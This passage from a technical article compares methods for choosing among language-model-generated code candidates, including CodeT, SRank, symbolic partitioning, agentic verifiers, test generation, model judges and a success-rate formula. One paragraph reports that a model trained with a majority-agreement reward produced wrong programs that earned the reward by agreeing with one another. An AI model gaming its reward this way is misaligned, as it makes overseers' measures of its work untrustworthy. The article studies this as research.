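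Voting can also favor programs that do nothing useful. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues imitated AlphaCode's clustering, programs that always returned `None`, 0 or an empty string formed large clusters. With one weak model, CodeGen, the largest cluster was right less often than a single direct answer (27.3% against 29.7% on HumanEval).

### Scoring programs and tests together

In CodeT, the model writes both programs and tests, and each test includes an expected output:

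1. Generate the programs and the tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 100 programs and up to 500 tests per HumanEval task.
2. Run every program on every test and record which tests it passes.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Score each group as tests passed × √(programs in the group).
5. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the model writes six tests for `busy_minutes` with the inputs in the table and the correct expected outputs. A, B and C pass four tests and score 4 × √3, or 6.9. D and E pass all six and score 6 × √2, or 8.5. Unlike the vote, CodeT picks one of the correct programs.

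The square root decides this case, because multiplying the number of tests by the number of programs, as the main text of the CodeT paper does, would give a tie at 12. The paper's appendices explain that the experiments used the square root of the number of programs, because passing more tests should count for more than having more programs that agree. One of the paper's examples confirms this. On a task to remove the vowels from a text, 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, while 41 programs that didn't handle capital letters passed 147. The plain product puts the wrong group first, by 6,027 to 5,270, but with the square root the correct group comes first, by 947 to 941, which matches the paper's ranking. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the square root for a similar reason, which is to stop large groups of mediocre programs from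 dominating.

Because of the square root, a correct group that passes r times as many tests as a wrong group wins if the wrong group has fewer than r² times as many programs. In the example, r is 6/4 and r² is 2.25, so two correct programs can beat four wrong ones but not five.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried each half of the score separately. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, choosing by group size alone solved 55.9% of the tasks, choosing by tests passed alone solved 58.4%, and the full score solved 65.8%. The weaker code-cushman-001 solved only 29.9% when choosing by tests alone, less than the 33.5% it solved by answering directly. Better tests help weak models a good deal. InCoder, another early model, went from 34.4% to 50.3% on MBPP when code-davinci-002 wrote its tests.

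SRank, the method that To, Nguyen and Bui (2023) introduced in *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*, changes two parts of CodeT. It groups programs by their outputs instead of the tests they pass, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers. It also gives a group credit for resembling other groups:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ Vⱼ

Iᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which groups i and j return the same output, and Vⱼ measures how good group j looks. The full method bases Vⱼ on both the group's size and the share of tests it passes.

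If V is only the size, SRank is the same as the soft vote. The wrong group in the example then scores 3 + 2 × 4/6, or 4.3, and beats the correct group, which scores 4. If V is the number of tests passed, the wrong group scores 8 and the correct group wins with 8.7. The improvement here comes entirely from the expected outputs.

To and colleagues reused the 100 programs per HumanEval task that Chen, Zhang and colleagues had generated with code-davinci-002. SRank solved 69.7% of the tasks, about four points more than CodeT. When To and colleagues removed the credit SRank gives a group for resembling other groups, the score fell to 66.1%, so nearly all of SRank's lead depends on that credit.

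### When the tests contain the same mistake

A model that misreads a task when writing programs may also misread it when writing tests. Suppose the model writes six new tests for the same five programs, and the tests' expected outputs are again the total length of the meetings.

| Meetings | Expected by the test | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 30) | 30 | pass | pass |
| (0, 30), (60, 90) | 60 | pass | pass |
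| (0, 30), (30, 60) | 60 | pass | pass |
| (0, 30), (20, 50) | 60 | pass | fail |
| (0, 60), (10, 20) | 70 | pass | fail |
| (0, 20), (0, 20) | 40 | pass | fail |

The wrong group now scores 6 × √3, or 10.4, and the correct group scores 3 × √2, or 4.2, so CodeT picks a wrong program. Counting the tests passed or taking a vote would also pick a wrong program. If the person who set the task had supplied an example with overlapping meetings, it would have ruled out A, B and C.

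The CodeT paper describes a similar case with real programs. The task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on "sum(first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three added only the first and last values, as intended, and passed 158. The wrong group scored higher, 276 to 274. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, code-cushman-001 produced a correct program, but it wasn't in the top group. The researchers attributed about 20% of these failures to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task.

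Language models often write wrong tests. Taherkhani and colleagues report that 35% to 51% of the tests that one of Google's small Gemma models wrote for BigCodeBench were valid. In *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report that 33% to 49% of the tests that five older models wrote for HumanEval were correct.

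CodeT can tolerate many wrong tests as long as their mistakes are unrelated to those in the programs. If nearly every program fails a wrong test, the test hardly affects the ranking. Wrong tests do harm when they share a misreading of the task with wrong programs, which then pass them. *B4* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined five models on HumanEval and found that wrong programs rarely passed wrong tests.

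Liu and colleagues therefore keep the test inputs but discard the expected outputs. Their method, DS3, is a soft vote in which programs with a better static score count for more. Software calculates this score from a program's style, likely errors and complexity, without running the program.

With 200 candidates per task from GPT-3.5-Turbo, DS3 solved 73.2% of HumanEval+, compared with 67.9% for CodeT and 58.8% for a single program. The figures were 81.7%, 78.1% and 68.4% on HumanEval, and 76.1%, 71.9% and 66.8% on MBPP. DS3 still solved 79.9% of HumanEval without the static scores, so most of its advantage came from the soft vote and from cleaning up the programs and inputs.

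The paper doesn't report how many tasks a perfect selector could solve with 200 candidates, but it does report this for five. On all three benchmarks, DS3 with 200 programs solved slightly fewer tasks than a perfect selector could have solved with only five. On HumanEval+, for example, at least one of five programs was correct on 74.0% of the tasks.

Discarding the expected outputs prevents wrong tests from counting against correct programs, but it also loses the information in the correct tests. With the first set of tests for `busy_minutes`, CodeT picked a correct program and a soft vote did not. Neither method can correct a misreading that most of the programs and tests share.

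Drawing more candidates doesn't correct it either. As the number of programs grows, each group's share stabilizes, and so does the choice. Chen, Liu and colleagues proved this for CodeT's plain product (tests passed × share of programs) with a fixed set of tests. The chance of an error approaches zero if the correct group has the highest product, and one if a wrong group does. Choosing by the number of tests passed has a different weakness, because with enough wrong programs, one will eventually pass as many tests as the correct ones by luck.

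### Searching for an input that separates two programs

The methods so far can detect a difference between programs only if a test input reveals it. On the first four inputs in the `busy_minutes` example, all five programs return the same answers. Symbolic execution can search for an input that reveals a difference. It runs a program with unknowns instead of actual values and records the conditions that lead to each result. A solver then looks for values that make two programs return different answers. For A and D, it might find the meetings (0, 2) and (1, 3), for which A returns 4 and D returns 3.

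Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, use this search to group candidates:

1. Discard the programs that fail the examples in the task.
2. Start the first group with one of the remaining programs, which becomes its representative.
3. Compare each further program with the representative of every existing group, beginning with the largest group.
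4. If the solver finds no valid input that separates the two within its time limit, add the program to that group.
5. If the program differs from every representative, start a new group with it.
6. Return the representative of the largest group.

If the task states limits on the inputs, the solver searches only within them. In one LiveCodeBench task, the input is a list of 1 to 13 whole numbers between −9 and 9. All ten candidates passed the examples, but the solver found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one of the first two returns 0 and the other returns 1. The ten programs ended up in four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

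Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. The solver has about 15 seconds for each comparison, and a difference that appears only in a long loop may take longer to find. The order of the programs can also matter because the method compares each one only with the representatives. These problems were uncommon. Across all experiments, 8,969 cases had at least two correct candidates, and in 5.6% of them the largest group was mostly wrong or had a wrong representative.

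Cho and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. With ten candidates, the method raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. CodeT averaged 79.3% and 61.1%, and SRank scored slightly higher than CodeT on both benchmarks.

The examples in the task account for about half of these gains. Without the filtering step, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, leaving the method slightly behind CodeT and SRank. So its lead over them probably comes more from the examples than from the solver. Removing the filter also roughly doubled the number of tasks on which the largest group was mostly wrong.

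However, the method takes little computation. Grouping ten candidates took an average of six to eight seconds of ordinary processor time per task, whereas generating CodeT's tests took more than a minute on an expensive graphics processor. The current version works only for Python.

### How much of the possible gain selection recovers

The table compares the main results. The ceiling is coverage, the score of a perfect selector.

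| Method | Model | Benchmark | Candidates | One program | Selected program | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT | code-davinci-002 | HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| SRank | code-davinci-002 | HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| Functional Majority Voting | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 64 | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| Symbolic partitioning | mean of seven models | HumanEval+ | 10 | 75.4% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
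| Symbolic partitioning | mean of seven models | LiveCodeBench | 10 | 56.5% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| DS3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | HumanEval+ | 200 | 58.8% | 73.2% | over 74.0% |

Where the ceiling is known, the methods recover between 42% and 61% of the possible gain. These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the experiments used different models and numbers of candidates, and the methods had access to different information. For example, Functional Majority Voting had the inputs of the hidden tests, while symbolic partitioning had the examples in the task.

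Some models gain much less than the averages suggest. With ten candidates on LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised Qwen3-14B only from 83.0% to 83.2%, although the ceiling was 92.2%. Symbolic partitioning reached 85.4%. The model solved most tasks directly, and on the rest its wrong programs may have agreed with one another too often for a group's size to show which programs were correct.

### The same candidates under different rules

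In *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) show that earlier methods, including CodeT and SRank, are forms of filtering, minimum Bayes risk selection or a combination of the two. They then compare many versions on the same 50 candidates per task from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2023. In the table, "supplied tests" are the examples that come with the task, and the votes use inputs written by the model.

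| How the program was chosen | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| Hard vote | 36.1% | 46.8% | 18.4% |
| Soft vote | 46.0% | 48.7% | 20.8% |
| CodeT | 43.3% | 49.4% | 19.6% |
| Supplied tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
| Supplied tests, then CodeT | 58.7% | 58.9% | 29.9% |
| Supplied tests, then soft vote | 64.2% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect selector | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

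The supplied tests are the best single signal on all three benchmarks, by about nine points or more. Once those tests have filtered the candidates, a soft vote adds one to five points, while CodeT adds almost nothing or slightly hurts. Li, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that asking a model for expected outputs as well as inputs gives it more chances to make mistakes.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the value of supplied tests, because some of a task's examples can also appear among its hidden tests. A program that passes those examples has then already passed some of the hidden tests. Still, the advantage is large, and writing one or two examples is far easier for a user than generating fifty programs.

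Better inputs, taken from the hidden tests, also raised the hard vote's score, from 36.1% to 69.5% on HumanEval+ but only from 18.4% to 21.6% on LiveCodeBench. The large gain on HumanEval+ may be partly an artefact of sampling the programs at a high temperature, 1.6. Simply discarding the programs that crashed on those inputs gave 69.8%, so most of the wrong programs on solvable tasks must have crashed. A stronger model's wrong programs usually run without crashing, so this check would usually miss them.

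The same study compared generating extra candidates with repeated revision, in which the model receives the results of the supplied tests and repairs its program. Revising only the selected program for up to three rounds left the HumanEval+ score at 64.2% and raised the MBPP+ score from 61.6% to 62.0%. Revising all the candidates for one round before choosing gave 65.3% and 63.5%. Later rounds barely improved the pool of candidates. Li, Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it's better to use computing time for varied parallel samples than for repeated revision.

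That conclusion applies to the small code models in the study, the newest of which date from 2024. The researchers suggest that these models had little training in debugging. Recent coding agents, which routinely run tests and repair their work, may benefit more from revision. The experiment also measures only what revision adds to fifty existing candidates. It doesn't compare fifty separate programs with one program revised fifty times, so it can't show which is the better use of the same budget.

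### Why agreement is not correctness

Every vote relies on wrong programs seldom agreeing with one another. In a test with the older models, To and colleagues found that only about 3% of all pairs consisted of two wrong programs with more than 70% of their outputs in common. But an average over all pairs can be low even if some tasks have a large group of identical wrong programs, and voting fails on those tasks. For example, many of the missile-launch programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues made the same geometry mistake.

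Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write LiveCodeBench programs and test inputs, then checked how often each program's output matched the most common one. About 74% of all the programs were wrong. Among those that matched on every input, 44.2% were wrong for the smaller model and 51.9% for the larger one. Among those that matched on half of the inputs or fewer, more than 91% were wrong. Matching on every input is therefore useful evidence, since it roughly doubles the chance that a program is correct, but that chance may still be only about even.

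Researchers also use agreement as a training reward, which lets a model learn from tasks that have no tests. Launer and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B-Instruct for programs that matched the majority. Its average score on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to wrong programs that earned the reward by agreeing with one another. Voting among the model's programs also gave slightly worse results after training.

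Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded agreement directly. They stopped rewarding high agreement and only discouraged the programs that agreed least with the rest, while limiting how random the model's output could become. Qwen3-4B's pass@1 then rose from 26.0% to 36.7%, and its pass@16 from 34.4% to 46.3%.

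## Choosing with purpose-built tests and model judges

Routine test inputs often fail to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. In the `second_largest` task, for example, the faulty one-liner `sorted(numbers)[-2]` is wrong on a list of two or more numbers only if the largest value appears more than once. If a script draws ten whole numbers at random between one and a billion, that happens about once in 200 million lists. Thousands of these random lists would not distinguish the faulty program from a correct one, but the list 5, 5, 3 would.

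*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) shows how much such ties hurt selection. With 500 candidates per task, it compares CodeT's choice with the best choice any rule could make from the same test results. The last row shows coverage, calculated from the published gaps.

| | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT | 77.5% | 84.1% | 26.3% | 54.7% |
| Best possible rule, same tests | 84.2% | 88.5% | 34.0% | 61.7% |
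| Perfect selector | 90.7% | 93.9% | 42.9% | 80.3% |

On BigCodeBench, a better selection rule could gain seven points. Gaining another 18.6 would require better tests, because right and wrong programs give the same results on the generated tests and no rule can distinguish them. Better tests don't have to be more accurate. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that partly wrong tests can still improve the ranking of programs, while correct but weak tests may have little effect.

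### Searching for an input on which two programs disagree

A solver can search for a separating input mathematically, as in symbolic execution. A language model can instead read both programs and work out where they might differ. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to do this for contest problems. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw two candidates at random and give the model the problem and both programs.
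2. Let the model write and run code over several turns. It can try inputs, compare outputs and check that an input obeys the problem's limits.
3. The model writes a short script that prints one input on which it expects the programs to differ.
4. Repeat with other pairs until there are 512 inputs.
5. Run every candidate on every input. For each input, the programs that return the most common output get one point.
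6. Submit the program with the most points.

To train the model, Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on about 60,000 successful attempts at the task by a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid input that separates the programs, 0 for a valid input that doesn't, and −1 for an invalid input.

In one problem, the program repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores their difference, aiming for the highest total. Two candidates passed all of the benchmark's tests, but the verifier found a list (98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96) for which one returned 159 and the other 167. The correct answer is 159. The program that returned 167 had paired numbers that can never become neighbours.

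The table shows results with 64 candidates per problem, averaged over five contest benchmarks. The reward model, explained below, scores programs without running them.

| How the program was chosen | Written by Qwen3-30B | Written by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5% | 50.1% |
| Reward model | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| CodeT | 46.8% | 54.9% |
| Vote on random inputs | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| Vote on the verifier's inputs | 51.1% | 59.5% |

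The paper's advertised gain of "up to +10-15%" is measured against picking a candidate at random. Compared with a vote on random inputs, the gain is 0.8 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The verifier averaged 49.3% and 58.1% with only eight candidates, so a small pool gives most of the benefit. The paper also reports much larger gains on hard problems from the OJBench benchmark, but those figures are inconsistent with its overall OJBench scores.

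The comparison also favors the verifier because it ignores differences in compute. Every method got 512 inputs or tests, but each of the verifier's inputs takes a session of several turns, while one short script can print any number of random inputs.

Training seems essential. When Ma and colleagues gave the same job to untrained Qwen3 models, with 64 inputs per problem, the selected programs solved 79% to 80% of LiveCodeBench, about the same as with 512 random inputs. The trained verifier reached 82.4%. Prompting a general model of this strength for a separating input may therefore gain little over random inputs, although a stronger model might do better.

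### Deciding which output is right

A separating input shows that at least one of two programs is wrong, but not which one. Ma and colleagues decide by majority, while Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, ask a model.

One system sets a solver against an attacker, and the same language model plays both roles. The solver uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and mostly extends the branches that have done best so far. Each branch is a line of reasoning, and after every new step the model writes a complete program. A program joins the pool of candidates if it passes the tests supplied with the task (at most five) and every test the attacker has added.

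The attacker reads the programs in the pool and searches a tree of testing ideas, such as checking the case N = 0. For each idea, the model writes several inputs, and the software keeps the one that divides the programs' outputs most. The model then acts as an arbiter, reading the problem, the input and the competing outputs, and either picks the correct output or discards the input. The solver's search gives less weight to reasoning that led to programs with any other output. Finally, the software ranks the programs by how many supplied tests they pass and uses the attacker's tests to break ties.

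Li, Liu and colleagues ran 16 rounds of search on 300 problems each from APPS and a similar collection, TACO. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a single program solved 25.7% of the APPS problems, the best of 16 independent samples 36.3%, tree search without an attacker 43.4%, and the full system 49.7%. The corresponding figures for TACO were 21.0%, 24.3%, 31.0% and 38.0%. Across this model and Qwen3-8B, the full system beat tree search without an attacker by 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points. The best alternative on TACO with Qwen3-4B-Instruct was a search method that looks ahead token by token, which solved 35.0%, only three points below the full system.

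Most of the attacker's value comes from the arbiter. When a majority vote supplied the expected outputs, only 37.9% of the attacker's tests on TACO were correct, compared with 79.9% with the arbiter. The score on APPS fell to 43.7%, almost the same as tree search without the attacker. Majority voting may have worked better for Ma and colleagues because their models were stronger. A random program by Qwen3-30B was right 42% of the time, while Qwen3-4B solved only 21% of TACO. When most programs are wrong, the majority output for a difficult input is often wrong too.

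Even with the arbiter, the attacker's tests make mistakes. Among programs that passed the supplied tests, they caught 165 of the 291 wrong ones and rejected 16.1% of the correct ones. By these figures, filtering raised the share of correct programs from about 48% to about 65%. An attacker that saw only the problem, not the candidate programs, scored more than three points lower on both collections.

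When two candidates pass the same tests, *BACE* (2026) has a model write a script that generates inputs to separate them. If the outputs differ, the system keeps both as rival tests and postpones deciding between them. At least one of these tests must be wrong, and both may be. As the system collects more results, it updates its confidence in each test and each program together.

### More tests, or tests that catch more bugs

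Generating more tests is simpler than searching for special inputs. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much the extra tests help. A model wrote up to 100 tests per problem, each with one or more inputs and expected outputs, and the software chose the program that passed the most tests.

With up to 200 candidates per HumanEval+ task, more tests consistently led to better choices. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more of them raised the score by about 11 points for programs written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and by 5 points for programs written by the 70-billion-parameter version. Scores improved most on harder problems. More tests could also make up for a weaker test writer. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was much worse than a 70-billion-parameter Llama when each wrote one test, but about equal when each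 wrote 100.

The researchers then trained a small test writer, CodeRM-8B, on tests that accepted a known correct program and rejected at least some wrong ones. It did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On HumanEval+, its tests raised the smaller Llama 3's score from 53.6% to 72.0%, compared with 65.3% for CodeT. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 83.0% to 86.4%, only about one point higher than with CodeT. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini rose from 34.8% to 39.2%, while CodeT barely helped. But on the harder contest problems used for the agentic verifier, choosing by the number of tests passed did slightly worse than a vote on random inputs. A test needs the correct output, and working that out for such a problem can be nearly as hard as solving it.

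More tests help mainly by averaging out wrong ones. A single CodeRM-8B test rejected 38.6% of correct programs, while 100 tests together rejected 22.7%. However, the 100 tests also accepted 16.5% of wrong programs, up from 11.2% with a single test.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MIST-RL* that, after the first few tests, adding more catches few new bugs. They had CodeRM-8B write 20 tests per HumanEval+ task and measured how many seeded bugs the tests caught. A seeded bug, or mutant, is a small deliberate change to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. A test catches it if the changed program gives a different result. The first five tests caught more than 85% of the seeded bugs that the full set of 20 caught.

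MIST-RL trains a model to write tests one after another and rewards a test only for bugs that the earlier tests missed. A test that catches nothing new is penalized, and the penalty grows with the number of tests already written. In one HumanEval task, a program must determine whether rotating a list can sort it. The correct program moves the first number to the end, then the first two, and so on, checking each time. A version with a deliberately added bug skips the first of these rotations. CodeRM-8B's test with 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 misses the bug because that list needs a later rotation. MIST-RL's test with 2, 1 catches it because only the skipped rotation sorts that list.

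On HumanEval+, MIST-RL's tests caught 74.0% of seeded bugs with 6.1 tests per task, compared with 45.5% and 7.6 tests for CodeRM-8B. The effect on selection was much smaller:

| Who wrote the tests | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random pick) | about 22.5% | about 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| CodeRM-8B | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| MIST-RL | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| Perfect selector | 70.1% | 75.0% |

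MIST-RL leads CodeRM-8B by five of the 164 tasks with ten candidates and by two with 20. The candidate pool was also unusually poor. It came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a random pick from that model solved 53.6% of the same benchmark in the CodeRM experiments. One explanation for the small gain is that seeded bugs are tiny errors in a correct program, whereas a model's wrong programs often come from misunderstanding the task, so tests that catch seeded bugs may miss the model's errors.

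### Choosing without running the code

Sometimes nobody can run the candidates, or the tests leave several tied. Three kinds of signal need only the text of the program.

One way to choose among candidates is by the probability the model assigns to each program, which the Codex researchers also tried. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probability while writing. But the probability measures how typical a program is, so a program with a common mistake can still score highly.

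A model can also act as judge. It can compare the candidates side by side and pick one, or read each separately and decide whether it is correct. In the second case, the software can run this check several times and use the share of "yes" answers as the candidate's score.

The third is a reward model, which is trained on labelled or ranked answers to score each answer. General reward models do poorly at choosing between candidate programs. In the experiments with the agentic verifier, one such model raised the average by about 0.4 points with eight candidates and lowered it with 64. In the CodeRM experiments, another raised the smaller Llama 3's result on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 62.2%, but lowered GPT-3.5's result on MBPP+ from 70.5% to 66.7%.

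### Combining a judge with tests

*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares these signals on Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. Models are trained on far less Verilog than Python, and they often write poor tests for it. Nine models wrote ten candidates for each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval-v2 and the 56 in ResBench. The table gives averages over the nine models.

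| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| Similarity of code and task description | 54.1% | 57.5% |
| CodeT, tests by the same model | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| CodeT, tests by GPT-5 | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Yang and colleagues' tests | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues' judge | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Their tests and judge together | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Perfect selector | 71.3% | 77.8% |

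Choosing the most probable program scored 35.5% on VerilogEval-v2, lower than the 41.8% for the same models' direct answers. Yang and colleagues could test this method only on the six open models, and they attribute the lower score to the models' unfamiliarity with Verilog. The direct answers are also hard to beat because an answer at temperature 0 is already close to the model's most probable program, while the ten candidates were sampled at temperature 1.

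The judge is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 47,000 verdicts, and it votes three times on each candidate. To combine it with the tests, the software groups the programs that pass and fail the same tests and gives each group

score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest share of "yes" votes in the group

It then submits the program with the most "yes" votes from the best group. Adding the judge to the tests raised the score by 7.1 points on VerilogEval-v2 and 5.8 on ResBench. Even when all ten candidates got the same test result, the judge raised the score from 74.9% to 79.4%.

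With this formula, the judge's votes can outweigh the test results. Suppose a correct program passes all five tests but gets no "yes" votes, so it scores 0.60. A wrong program in another group that fails three of the five tests but gets three "yes" votes scores 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 and wins. Allowing this is reasonable because the generated tests rejected nearly half of all correct programs. They accepted only 12.8% of wrong ones on VerilogEval-v2 and 6.6% on ResBench, so passing was stronger evidence that a program was correct than failing was that it was wrong.

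Letting the judge overrule the tests does harm when the tests are right and the judge is wrong. Used alone, the judge ranked a wrong program above every correct one on 5.7% of the VerilogEval-v2 problems that had a correct candidate, and on 8.4% of those in ResBench. It was also inconsistent on ResBench, giving the two programs different scores in 27.4% of pairs where both passed every hidden test, and in 16.4% of pairs with identical code. Grouping programs by their test results reduces this problem because all programs in a group share one score.

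Strong models benefited least. On VerilogEval-v2, adding the judge lowered the score for GLM-4.6's programs from 82.1% to 81.4%, a loss of one problem, while CodeT with GPT-5's tests reached 85.9%. GPT-5's direct answers also solved 85.9% of the benchmark, and every method of selecting among its candidates did worse, including the tests and judge together (84.0%). A perfect selector would have reached 92.3%, so the candidates included correct programs for some problems that the direct answers missed.

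Showing the judge the test results before it voted lowered the average by about 4.5 points on both benchmarks. The judge tended to approve programs that had passed and reject those that had failed, so its vote added little. The two signals weren't independent even when the judge didn't see the test results. Among VerilogEval-v2 cases with both right and wrong candidates, both signals chose a wrong program 16.1% of the time, against the 9.4% expected by chance. An ambiguous specification can mislead the test writer and the judge in the same way.

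### Four kinds of signal on the same candidates

*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 selection rules on the same set of candidates. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from a compiled program. A model trained for this task wrote 100 candidates in C for each compiled function, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and each rule chose among those that compiled. The functions came from HumanEval, translated into C, and from ExeBench, a collection of real code from GitHub. The model received them either as assembly, a direct listing of the machine instructions, or as rough C-like code from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler.

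| Signal | HumanEval, Ghidra | HumanEval, assembly | ExeBench, Ghidra | ExeBench, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 68.2% | 47.0% | 69.5% | 59.4% |
| Similarity to the input (best rule on average) | 66.2% | 51.6% | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| Agreement with other candidates | 71.6% | 51.9% | 72.5% | 62.3% |
| Model's own probability | 73.3% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 65.1% |
| Running the program | 70.8% | 51.8% | 86.3% | 75.4% |
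| Perfect selector | 92.7% | 80.4% | 86.8% | 75.7% |

When no code was run, the model's own probability was the best signal for choosing a candidate in three of the four settings, beating a random pick by five to eight points. This differs from the Verilog result, but the model here was trained for exactly this task, and a random pick is an easier baseline than a direct answer. Agreement here means similar text, not matching outputs, so we can infer little from it about the votes on behavior described earlier.

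Selecting candidates by running them looks almost perfect on ExeBench because the selector counted how many of the benchmark's own test assertions each candidate passed. Mächtle and colleagues acknowledge that someone decompiling unknown software has no such tests. The low scores on HumanEval are harder to explain, because a rule that counts passed assertions should find a fully correct candidate whenever there is one. Mächtle and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplicity of the tasks, but a problem in how their software converted the assertions seems more likely.

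### What each method needs

| Method | Needed to choose a program | Needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on separating inputs | Interpreter or compiler, the input limits, a model that writes input generators | Pairs of programs that differ on a known input |
| AdverMCTS | Interpreter, a few supplied tests, a model able to judge outputs | Nothing |
| CodeRM and MIST-RL | Interpreter, a model that writes tests | Known correct programs, and wrong ones or seeded bugs |
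| Model's own probability | The probability of each token | Nothing |
| Model judge | The task and the code | Nothing for a general model, labelled verdicts for a specialised one |
| Reward model | The task and the code | Labelled or ranked answers |

A programmer who wants a self-contained Python function can use the first three methods, because they have an interpreter and can usually state which inputs are valid. Contest problems are the easiest case because they specify the input format and limits exactly. Code that depends on a live database or special hardware is harder to run hundreds of times, so a model judge may be the only practical option. Anyone who runs an open model can get token probabilities, but Yang and colleagues couldn't get them for the three models they used through a commercial service.

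Few users have labelled data. They can download a trained model instead, but it may not work well on other tasks. Yang and colleagues say that adapting their system to another circuit-design language would mean rebuilding both of its data sets and retraining. Their method also takes 15 to 20 seconds per problem on a single consumer graphics card, compared with about two for a direct answer.

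## Why more candidates stop helping when the check is imperfect

Every selection method described so far sometimes accepts a wrong program. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a correct program, but it also contains more wrong ones, and some of them pass. How much extra candidates help therefore depends on the error rates of the verifier, the set of tests, model judge or other check that accepts or rejects programs.

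### The success rate and its ceiling

In the simplest case, a model writes N candidates, the verifier accepts some of them, and the selector submits one of those at random. If the verifier accepts none, the task counts as failed. Three probabilities determine the result:

- p, the chance that a candidate is correct
- t, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate
- f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one

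The chance that a candidate is correct and passes is a = tp. The chance that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is s = a + f(1 − p). All N candidates fail to pass with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A passing program is correct with probability a/s, and the same is true of one picked at random from those that pass. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

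*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a longer version for candidates from several models. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct.

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time, and the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Then the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.285, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355. The ceiling on the success rate is a/s, or about 0.80.

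| Candidates | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.793 | 0.972 |
| 20 | 0.803 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.803 | 1.000 |

Going from one candidate to five adds 43 points, going from five to ten adds 8, and all further candidates together add 1. With a single candidate, the verifier makes results slightly worse, because it rejects one in twenty correct programs and there is nothing else to submit.

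The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p)

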